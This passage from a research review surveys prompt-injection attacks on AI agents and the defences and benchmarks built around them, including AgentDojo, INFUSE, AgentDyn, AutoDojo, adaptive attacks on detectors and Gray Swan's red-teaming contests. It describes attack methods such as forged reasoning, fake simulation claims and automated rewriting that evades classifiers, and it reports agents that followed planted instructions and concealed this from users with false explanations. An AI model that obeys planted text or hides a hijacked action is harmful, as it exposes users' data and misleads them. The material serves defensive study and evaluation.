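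ROPE accepts values from three kinds of source: the user's own request and identity, authenticated sources that the user named, and protected records such as a list of past transactions. Unlike CaMeL, it doesn't fix the sequence of tool calls in advance, so the agent can adapt to what it finds. Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write can't reach a parameter restricted to these sources. Rephrasing the attack makes no difference, because the verifier checks where the value came from and ignores the argument for using it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem therefore no longer applies to pairs of states that this check can distinguish, such as a genuine invoice and a forged one with identical text.

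Ma and colleagues compared ROPE with other defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which tasks depend on information the agent finds along the way. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model. The first figure in each row is the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | The agent runs without restrictions |
| ROPE | 36.7% | Checks the source of sensitive values |
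| DRIFT | 18.3% | Compares actions with an expected sequence |
| PFI | 15.0% | Controls how untrusted data can flow |
| Progent | 6.7% | Allows or denies tool calls according to the user's request |

ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%. But the ten-point fall in completed tasks is more than a fifth of the agent's original completion rate. The guarantee also depends on the router, which is a language model. The router never reads planted text, so an attacker can't use it to influence the router, but the router could misunderstand the user and accept a source that the user didn't intend. Ma and colleagues also assume that the tools and their descriptions are honest, so the proof doesn't cover a malicious tool server of the kind described in the previous section.

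### False data inside a permitted action

In another of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan has two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss. An attacker who can send the user a calendar invitation can't add a third step, and can't change the recipient if the plan fixes the address. But the text of the invitation becomes part of the email, so the attacker can insert a false meeting or a message aimed at the boss's assistant, even though the user requested every tool call.

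A stricter policy could forbid the assistant to email anything an outsider wrote, but that would also block most real schedules, since other people write many of the invitations in a working calendar. Labels on each value could help the developer choose a less drastic rule, such as including only meetings with authenticated organisers. That rule would exclude a stranger impersonating a colleague, but not an attacker who had taken over the colleague's account or a colleague who was lying.

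The same gap affects answers that involve no sensitive action. ROPE's threat model excludes attacks that mislead the user through the agent's reply, and CaMeL's control over tool calls can't establish whether a summary is accurate. An attacker could send an email that falsely claims the contract deadline has moved to next month but contains no instruction to the assistant. Planting false facts in place of commands is sometimes called agent data injection. If the assistant reports the new date as fact, the user may miss the real deadline even though the software followed its plan. Naming the sender beside the date would at least give the user a reason to check it.

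## Benchmarks that replay fixed attacks

Most deployed agents lack guarantees like those of CaMeL or ROPE, so developers have to attack an agent to learn how well it withstands planted text. An injection benchmark uses a fixed set of tasks and attacks to let researchers compare models and defences under the same conditions.

### AgentDojo and its three measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that many later ones extend or criticise. It simulates an office suite with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. In one task, a user asks how many appointments they have today. The agent has to read the calendar to answer, so a test can hide the attack in a calendar entry, at a placeholder called the injection point. The attacker's goal comes from a separate list and might be to email a security code from the user's inbox to an outsider.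 The benchmark puts this goal in a stock message that tells the agent to deal with it first, and inserts the message at the injection point. When the agent has finished, one program checks whether it counted the appointments correctly and another checks whether it sent the code.

Pairing each of the 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same setting, out of 27 goals in total, produces 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number at over 900. Debenedetti and colleagues used programs instead of a language model to judge the results because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model judging it.

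AgentDojo reports utility without attack, utility under attack and the ASR, and counts each test case as one attempt. The agent earns credit for utility under attack only if it completes the user's task without any harmful side effects from the attack. An agent that counts the appointments but also sends the code therefore adds to the ASR and earns no credit for utility under attack.

In 2024 the stock message made GPT-4o carry out the attacker's goal in 45.8% of cases. Adding the correct names of the user and the model raised the rate only to 47.7%, and getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%. Attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker controlled much of what the tools returned. The models are now old, but researchers still use the benchmark, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on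 it.

### The defences that researchers usually test

One group of defences changes only the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text. It can wrap every tool result in special delimiters and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them, or encode the text so that it looks different from the rest of the prompt. A developer can also add a warning to the system prompt that tells the model to obey only the user. Another option, known as sandwiching, is to repeat the user's request after each tool call. All of these rely on the model to respect the marking or the warning. Ye and colleagues found that a text's style affects models more than its role markers do, which is a reason to doubt that it always will.

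Detectors are guard models that check each tool result before the agent reads it. Several common ones, including ProtectAI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small classifiers trained to recognise injections. If the classifier flags a result, the surrounding software stops the agent or discards the result. Discarding a whole email because of one planted sentence also loses any legitimate content, such as a contract deadline, so some newer tools, including DataFilter, try to remove only the suspicious part.

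StruQ and SecAlign instead train the model to ignore instructions in data. StruQ divides each prompt into the user's query and the outside data, then fine-tunes the model to respond only to the query. SecAlign uses preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour responses that follow the user's query over responses that follow an instruction in the data. In both cases the model learns this behaviour in training and may fail to apply it to an unfamiliar attack.

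When Debenedetti and colleagues tested defences on GPT-4o, a simple tool filter lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. Before reading any outside data, the model chose the tools it needed for the user's task, and the software disabled the others. This worked particularly well mainly because many of the user tasks only required reading, while the attacks required sending or changing something. The filter could not help in the 17% of test cases where the user's task needed the same tools as the attack. Another defence, the ProtectAI detector, flagged too much harmless text and considerably reduced the number of tasks the agent completed.

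### INFUSE: longer work at a command line

AgentDojo's agents choose from a short list of tools made for each setting. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have a command line, a single tool that lets them read files, install software or contact a server. The benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs, deploying software and organising files, with limits of 20 to 60 steps. Its 56 attack scenarios cover five kinds of harm: stealing data, altering data, gaining extra privileges, disabling safeguards and introducing untrusted software. The researchers planted the attacks in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives.

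They tested 19 models in a minimal agent program, Mini-SWE-Agent, and collected 41,824 attacked runs, of which 26,220 had no added defence. Each run received two security scores. GPT-4o-mini read the record of the run and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. Separate scripts checked for concrete evidence, such as a changed file or a request to the attacker's server. Without added defences, the ASR averaged 19.6% across the models according to the judge and 15.4% according to the scripts. The table shows results for eight of the models.

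| Model | ASR, judge | ASR, scripts | User tasks completed under attack, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 63.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 42.5% |

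The judge's figures range from 3.2%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 41.9%. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading Sonnet's score as resistance, because many of its runs ended early when they reached the spending limit. The next lowest figure is 8.4%, for GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5.

GPT-5's row also shows that INFUSE defines utility under attack differently from AgentDojo. INFUSE gives credit for finishing the user's task even when the agent also obeyed the attacker, so GPT-5 could complete 94.3% of tasks while following the injection in about a quarter of runs. The model often treated the planted instructions as required steps in the user's task. Its users would usually have received the work they asked for and had little reason to check for anything else.

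More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 did worse than both the smaller GPT-5 Nano and the newer GPT-5.4. In the Llama and Gemma families, the larger model had the lower ASR. The smallest Qwen model did best in its family, but it was also from a newer generation. Across models, ASR had a correlation of −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. This suggests that stronger models resist attacks slightly better, but the comparison covers only 16 models and leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, so the correlation could easily be due to chance. Models that took more steps on the unattacked tasks tended to have a higher ASR (correlation about 0.50). This relationship disappeared within a single model, so the benchmark gives no evidence that length alone makes a run more vulnerable.

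No model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of attacked runs. This rate is a poor measure of resistance because when an agent pointed out the injection, declined it and continued with the task, the judge classed the run as "not compromised" rather than as a refusal. Human labellers found that the agent had recognised and rejected the attack in 34 of 211 runs, in a sample weighted towards difficult cases.

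By the same labels, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people thought the agent had complied, and wrongly flagged 13 of the other 151. A majority vote among three judges from different companies agreed with people much better. On a broader sample of 2,996 runs, however, GPT-4o-mini reported slightly more successful attacks than the majority vote (19.5% compared with 17.6%), so the overall ASR could be too high or too low. The three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, so the ranking is probably more dependable than any single percentage.

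### What the defences did in INFUSE

Nguyen and colleagues compared five defences on 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Because of this selection, attacks on undefended agents succeeded 58.2% of the time, about three times the rate for the whole benchmark.

| Defence | How it works | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent reads tool results as they are | 58.2% |
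| Instructional hardening | Brackets the user's task, tells the model to obey only that, and repeats the warning after every tool result | 14.3% |
| Delimiters | Mark each tool result with its source and a short warning | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing | The model rewrites tool results as neutral information first | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | A chat-safety classifier blocks results it considers malicious | 43.8% |
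| Llama Guard | Another chat-safety classifier does the same | 44.0% |

Instructional hardening was the most effective defense and among the easiest to add, since it needs only a few extra sentences of warning. Its effect on user tasks varied widely between models. The share completed rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 for GPT-4o-mini, but fell by 16.9 for Gemma 3 12B. The warning could help a model that had been abandoning tasks to follow planted instructions, but might lead another to ignore text it needed. Developers would have to test it on the model they use.

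The two chat-safety classifiers did much worse, probably because their makers designed them to recognise harmful conversation. Many of INFUSE's attacks ask for something that looks like routine maintenance, such as changing the version of a software package. The request is dangerous only because of who made it and which version they chose, and the text may not show either. Four of the five models ran the prompt-based defences on only seven of the ten tasks. This makes small differences in the table unreliable, but it is unlikely to explain the gap of almost 30 points between hardening and the classifiers.

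In further tests, Meta's SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 70B had an ASR of 7.8%, compared with 29.6% for the original model. The researchers also adapted Progent, which restricts tool calls, and some of CaMeL's principles to a command line. Neither adaptation produced a measurable improvement on any of five models, and Progent raised the ASR of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 6.5% to 27.1%. The CaMeL adaptation omitted the separate planner and quarantined reader, so these results do not contradict CaMeL's guarantee. They do show how much protection is lost when rules must interpret free-form commands instead of tool calls with a named recipient or amount.

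### AgentDyn: changing the tasks

A defence can also look good because the tasks suit it. In AgentDojo, a user might ask the agent to pay the bill in a particular file. The agent can tell from the request alone that it must read the file and then send money. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after starting. They also found few cases of outside text containing an instruction the agent should follow. A defence could therefore do well by making the agent keep to its first plan and ignore every instruction in outside text.

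AgentDyn's 60 tasks remove both shortcuts. A bank may ask the agent to enter a code it has just sent by email, or a website may offer an invoice only after the agent fills in a form. The agent has to follow these instructions to finish the task, while resisting others that an attacker has planted nearby. The tasks average 7.1 steps and involve about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and one or two applications in AgentDojo. Together with 28 attacker goals, they make up 560 test cases. The results below are for GPT-4o, except for SecAlign, which is a separate model.

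| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
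| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

Every defence that brought GPT-4o's ASR below 5% also prevented the agent from doing much of its work. PIGuard and ProtectAI misclassified helpful instructions as attacks. The tool filter disabled tools that the agent later needed, and CaMeL completed no tasks because each one required steps that its planner couldn't predict. PromptGuard 2 allowed normal work when there was no attack. During attacks, it discarded whole tool results, including the information in them, but still missed enough injections to leave the ASR at 27.2%. Some of AgentDyn's developers also worked on PIGuard and DRIFT, so the benchmark does not favour its developers' own defences.

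Every AgentDyn task is designed to expose this weakness. In ordinary use, some requests can be planned in advance, so a defence that scores zero here could still be useful for those. The tests also omit a common guardrail. Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, and Li and colleagues told them to complete everything without asking. That made the runs easier to score, but a real user might have caught some of the attacks when asked to confirm.

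Where the attack text is placed also matters. In one AgentDojo task, the agent visits a colleague's personal website to find her email address, and the benchmark inserts the attack into the main text of the page. Li et al. object that the colleague has no reason to attack anyone, so the agent has some reason to treat the page as her own words. AgentDyn puts its web injections in advertising space, which a stranger could buy. This is a more realistic test of attacks through advertisements, but an attacker who took over the colleague's site could still write in the main text.

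### AutoDojo: changing the attacks

A fixed attack becomes less informative over time because developers can train models and defences on it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, report that no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against their defence, across three types of injection and three models. The best competing defences had average attack success rates between 1.5% and 7.3%, which leaves little room to distinguish a good defence from a better one. Even without a defence, the stock message may now rarely succeed. On AgentDyn, it succeeded in 0.4% of cases against GPT-5-mini, 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.0% against GPT-5.1. Li and colleagues think newer models have probably seen such attacks in training, which is partly why they chose older models for their main comparison.

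*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks of AgentDojo and AgentDyn but generates new attack text for each combination of model and defence. It starts with known injections and records how often each succeeds. A second language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives the scores, generates possible reasons for the failures, and writes a new version. After six rounds, the program keeps the most successful new text. The attacking model receives only the number of successes, with no information about which defence is active. It also can't tailor the text to one user's request, because the same planted text has to work on agents doing different tasks.

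On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every copy of the stock attack, but the rewritten attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases. PIGuard had learned to recognise something about the stock message that the attacker could remove without changing the goal. Rewriting also raised the attack success rate from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI, and from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, which restricts the agent's actions but also uses a language model to look for conflicting instructions. The increase was smaller on other models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rewritten attacks succeeded against PIGuard in only 4.6% of cases.

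CaMeL and ROPE, which check where values came from, resisted attacks much better. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest loss of utility on four of the five main models. Progent and ROPE reduced utility by at most seven percentage points, while PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of tasks completed by a quarter to a half. The lead researcher on AutoDojo also led the work on ROPE, so an independent comparison would be useful.

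The attacks' success depended heavily on how precisely the user described the task. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into those that specify everything, those that leave a detail to outside text (such as the amount on a bill), and those that leave the action itself open (such as doing whatever is on a to-do list). With no defence, the stock attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of the open-ended cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups. Rewritten attacks got past PIGuard in 54.2% of the open-ended cases and 17.3% of the fully specified ones. An agent working through a to-do list is meant to follow the instructions in it, so an attacker can add the harmful request as another item. These percentages are probably based on a small number of tasks, since few tasks in AgentDojo require a change of plan.

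An attacker could achieve more than AutoDojo's results show. Against some weak defences, the rewritten text did worse than the stock message because AutoDojo required it to differ from the injections it started with. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, and attackers with more time or knowledge of the defence can do considerably more damage. INFUSE found that instructional hardening worked, but it used a fixed set of scenarios and did not rewrite the attacks in response to the warning.

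### Resisting an attack or failing to carry it out

An agent may have a low ASR only because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's goal. One of AgentDojo's travel attacks asks the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email the user's personal details to someone. The attack never succeeded against GPT-4o in the original tests, although the model often did one of the two things. The automatic check records a failed attack in such cases, even if the model sent the user's details to a stranger.

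This also helps explain why more capable models were often easier to attack in the 2024 tests. Weaker models sometimes accepted the planted instruction but made a mistake carrying it out. INFUSE's two scores may reflect the same gap between attempting an attack and completing it. For Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, the judge flagged 29.9% of runs as influenced by the attack, but the scripts found evidence of success in only 16.2%. For GPT-5, the figures were almost equal, at 26.3% and 25.8%. The scripts can also count an ordinary action as part of an attack, so the difference between the scores only roughly indicates how often an agent tried and failed.

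AgentDojo partly addresses this problem. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, it also gives each attacker's goal to the agent as an ordinary user request, to see whether the agent can achieve it. Suppose an agent achieves 20% of the goals when they arrive as planted text. If it achieves 80% when the user asks directly, it is resisting most of the attacks. If it achieves only 22%, it is obeying almost every instruction it can carry out. The comparison is less clear when the agent refuses a direct request because it looks harmful, since the agent might have been able to complete it.

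Differences in ability can also distort comparisons between agent programs. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 successful attacks from their main tests and repeated them in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, without changing the underlying models. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. The program around a model may therefore offer substantial protection, but some of the attacks would probably have failed on a second attempt in the original program too. GPT-4o-mini also completed only 20.5% of the users' tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, so some attacks may have failed because the agent never reached the planted text or couldn't carry out its instructions.

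On AgentDyn, SecAlign training lowered the ASR of Llama 3.3 70B only from 11.9% to 9.0%. But the trained model also had many more opportunities to follow an attacker's instructions, because it completed 55% of the user tasks when there was no attack, compared with 10% for the original model. On INFUSE, where 29.6% of attacks succeeded against the original model, the same training reduced the ASR by almost three-quarters.

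## Adaptive attackers and public competitions

Developers have to commit to a defence first, so attackers can study it and respond. Unlike AutoDojo's attacking model, a real attacker may know exactly which defence is in use. ProtectAI's detector and Meta's PromptGuard are public models that anyone can run. An attacker with an ordinary account on a commercial agent can also test an attack privately until it works, then send it to a victim.

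Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that a test is misleading unless the attacker in it has this advantage. They point to research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a classifier mislabel them, where researchers regularly used variants of simple, known attacks to break defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues think developers of language-model defences now test less well than that field did a decade ago. Many replay a fixed list of old injections, or run a general attack algorithm on a small budget without adjusting it to the defence. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) calls the ageing of such fixed tests temporal staleness and lists it as one of three core weaknesses of security benchmarks for agents.

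Since Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote on military ciphers in 1883, cryptographers have assumed that the enemy knows how a system works. Nasr and colleagues make the same assumption and also give the attacker a large computing budget. They wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, and did not try to measure the effort required. By their standard, a defence is insecure even if breaking it takes a day on a cluster of rented processors.

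### Four kinds of attacker

Every attack in the study follows the same loop, in which the attacker proposes a batch of texts, scores how well each one worked, and uses the best to write the next batch. The four kinds of attacker differ in who or what proposes the texts.

A gradient attack uses the model's internal parameters to calculate which changes in wording would bring the output closer to what the attacker wants, so the attacker needs access to those parameters. It works poorly on text because a sentence can't be changed by a tiny amount, as an image can. Nasr and colleagues consider the method unreliable and used it on only one defence.

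A reinforcement-learning attack trained another language model to write the injections. This attacking model made five attempts per session and received the target's response and a score after each attempt. The attack used data from 32 sessions per case to update the model's weights. The attacking model also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence.

The search attack repeatedly varied its best attempts without changing the attacking model's weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro received a sample of earlier attempts with their results and wrote eight variations at a time. Another model scored each variation from 1 to 10, and the program kept a varied pool of the best. The attack was limited to 800 queries to the target. Against detectors, the attacker also received the detector's confidence score.

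For the human attack, the researchers ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them whether a defence was active.

Automated attackers can also exploit the scoring. One learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The higher score was not evidence about the defence, so the researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand.

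### Published success rates and adaptive ones

The study covered 12 defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Seven of the defences in the study run alongside an agent on AgentDojo. The static column below gives the success rate of AgentDojo's stock message, and the search columns give the share of cases where the search attack found at least one working injection. The static rate and utility are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

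| Defence | Static ASR | Search ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search ASR, GPT-5 Mini | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74.2% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75.3% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73.2% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39.2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39.2% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72.2% |
| Model Armor (Google's commercial filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 58.8% |
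| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 57.7% |

The stock message never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search attack broke the undefended model in three-quarters of cases. A developer who ran only the standard benchmark would have wrongly concluded that the undefended model was safe. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the remaining figures too.

Attacks on the MELON defence succeed more often when they are designed around how it works. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from planted text, since the second run didn't include the user's request. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search for attacks that used no information about MELON still succeeded in 76% of cases, because some injections happened to work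 only in the first run. When the attacking model was given MELON's design, it wrote text that had a different effect when the agent was summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

Defenses that rely on training did no better. Meta's SecAlign model had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case tested, usually by imitating the developer's instructions. It also got past Data Sentinel, which hides a secret phrase in a test prompt and flags any text that stops the model from repeating it. The attack redefined the task while still letting the model repeat the phrase.

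These figures count a case as a success if any one of up to 800 tries works, so they aren't comparable with a rate per attempt. AutoDojo's rewritten text got past PIGuard in 4.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro here. Much of that gap probably comes from AutoDojo's limits on its attacker.

A defence that fails this test can still make an attacker's work harder. The search typically needed 14 queries to break undefended Llama 3.3 70B and 37 to break its SecAlign version. On one task in the human contest, MELON reduced the success rate of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning switched on, from 11.1% to 0.4%. That may not matter to an attacker who can rehearse, but it would matter to a stranger with one chance to send an email. Other defences didn't have this effect. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded on the undefended version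 of one task and 43.7% on the version with spotlighting. Each contest comparison covers a single task, so the increase may reflect practice, but the result gives no clear sign that spotlighting helped.

On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the automated search attack attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. People as a group had an advantage because they had hundreds of independent starts, while the search had one. Of the three individuals who attempted all 29, only the best, with 75%, beat the search.

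Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because most of the attacks they chose are guaranteed to fail against those designs. Five of the researchers had helped design CaMeL. The team suggests testing such designs on tasks where the plan depends on what the agent reads. The branch-steering attack described earlier could be one such test.

### The 2025 agent red-teaming competition

Large public contests apply the same principle to whole models. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) invited the public to attack 22 anonymous models acting as agents, with prizes that totalled $171,800. Participants tried to elicit 44 harmful behaviours, including copyright breaches and leaks of personal information. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000, or about one in 29, succeeded.

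According to Gray Swan, attack success rates ranged from 1.47% to 6.49% depending on the model. Participants could try again after a failed attack, so a low success rate did not mean an agent was secure. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a benchmark of 4,700 attacks selected from the contest, which its developers ran on 19 models. After roughly 10 to 100 queries per behaviour, most agents had violated their policies on nearly all of the behaviours. The speaker in a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, said the attacks worked on other models 15% to 50% of the time.

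### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's next large contest covered only attacks through planted text. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Four of the scenarios were a pilot, so the final results cover 37. Dziemian and colleagues published the report on the contest in March 2026, and the contract deadline example in the first section comes from it.

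The scenarios covered three settings: tool use, where the agent called functions to do things such as send an email or operate a smart home; coding, where it worked on a software project; and computer use, where it operated a screen with mouse and keyboard. A participant picked a scenario and one of the anonymous models. They saw the system prompt, the user's request and the conversation so far, then filled in the part of a tool result that an outsider could control.

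Two judges assessed each submission. A program, the tool judge, checked whether the agent had carried out the exact harmful action, such as a particular function call with particular arguments. A language model, the prompt judge, scored the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One criterion was concealment, and another was whether the agent gave the user a false but convincing reason for its action. For example, if a comment in a build file led a coding agent to run a destructive command, the agent also had to present the command as routine maintenance. The prompt judge didn't see the planted text, which made it harder for an attacker to fool both the judge and the agent.

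Participants successfully attacked every model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse the data, stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that the models nevertheless differed sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5% of about 12,000, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13.

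General ability explained little of the difference in attack success rates between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. Across all the models, the correlation between GPQA Diamond score and attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily have arisen by chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more.

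| Setting | ASR, all models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% | 8.9% | 0.6% |
| Computer use | 3.13% | 16.2% | 1.1% |
| Coding | 2.51% | not stated | not stated |

Tool use was the most vulnerable setting on average, but both the weakest and the strongest model were about twice as vulnerable in computer use. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding figure was low because they built those scenarios from records of real coding agents, which may resemble the material developers use in safety training. The coding attacks may also have been harder, since the three settings used different scenarios with different goals. The published margins of error are below 0.2 percentage points, but they reflect only the number of attempts, and the 50 most active participants were responsible for about 88% of the activity.

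Participants' techniques mattered less than their choice of target. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, most of which succeeded between 3% and 4.3% of the time. Forged reasoning succeeded most often, which is consistent with Ye and colleagues' experiments, and emotional appeals succeeded least often, at 1.6%. Because an average attempt combined four strategies, these rates don't isolate the effect of any one of them.

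### What the concealment rule leaves out

Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, says the contest asked whether an attacker can hijack an agent without the user noticing. This is the right test for many attacks. If an assistant hides the deadline message but tells the user, the user can open the inbox and undo the damage.

Other harm is complete as soon as the agent acts. If an agent sends a password to a stranger and later reports this honestly, the user can change the password but can't recall the message. For these cases the headline rates are too low, because they exclude attacks in which the agent obeyed but failed the prompt judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also satisfied the prompt judge, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the attempts in which it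 carried out the harmful action also satisfied the prompt judge. Dividing its headline rate of 0.5% by 23.7% gives a rough estimate that it carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times the headline rate.

Part of Opus 4.5's lead therefore comes from what it told the user. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro shrinks from about seventeen-fold to about eightfold when only the action counts. That is still large, and it is more useful for a model to reveal a successful attack than to hide it.

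### How attacks spread between models

After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on the 13 original models and two others. Three of the original models and one of the additions couldn't process images, so they were tested only on the 2,449 attacks that didn't involve computer use. Of the whole set, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5.

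How well an attack transferred to other models depended heavily on which model it had first beaten. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models, but in only 1% of reruns on Sonnet 4.5 and in none on Opus 4.5. An attacker who gets past the strongest model can therefore expect the same attack to work on many others. Developers may learn almost nothing about a strong model if they test it only with attacks found on a weak open one.

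Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The figures also fit a simpler explanation. If attacks vary in strength and models vary in resistance, an attack strong enough to beat the best model will usually beat the others, even without a deeper weakness. Only 44 attacks in the set came from Opus 4.5, so its percentages are fairly uncertain. The set also leans towards attacks on weak models, with 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, which partly explains why Opus 4.5 did so well in the reruns.

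Some attacks needed hardly any changes to work elsewhere. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical texts that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In them, the participant told the agent that its surroundings were a simulation and claimed to offer the controls. When participants discovered templates of this type, the number of successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose abruptly. A company can't rely on its agent's obscurity for protection if a text written for a different product will work on it.

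### Two hundred attempts

An attacker can often try more than once, so even a 0.5% success rate can be a serious risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.005 and *n* = 200, that chance is about 63%. An attacker would need 139 attempts on Opus 4.5 for a better than even chance, and eight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For attacks that don't need concealment, about 35 attempts on Opus 4.5 would be enough, using the rough 2% estimate above.

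Real attempts are not independent, which can make an attacker's overall chance of success higher or lower than independence would predict. Some targets are much easier than others. Suppose that half of all scenarios are impossible to break and that 1% of attempts succeed on the other half. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but 200 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario would succeed at least once only about 43% of the time, because half of the scenarios cannot be broken. The results for Opus 4.5 are somewhat similar, with 24 of the 37 scenarios unbroken. Repeating a failed text is also unlikely to work, although the same text can succeed on one run and fail on another.

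Published tests that report attack success rates for several numbers of attempts can serve as a check. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, so its single-attempt success rate is much higher than the Arena's. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for newer models on a later benchmark.

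| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
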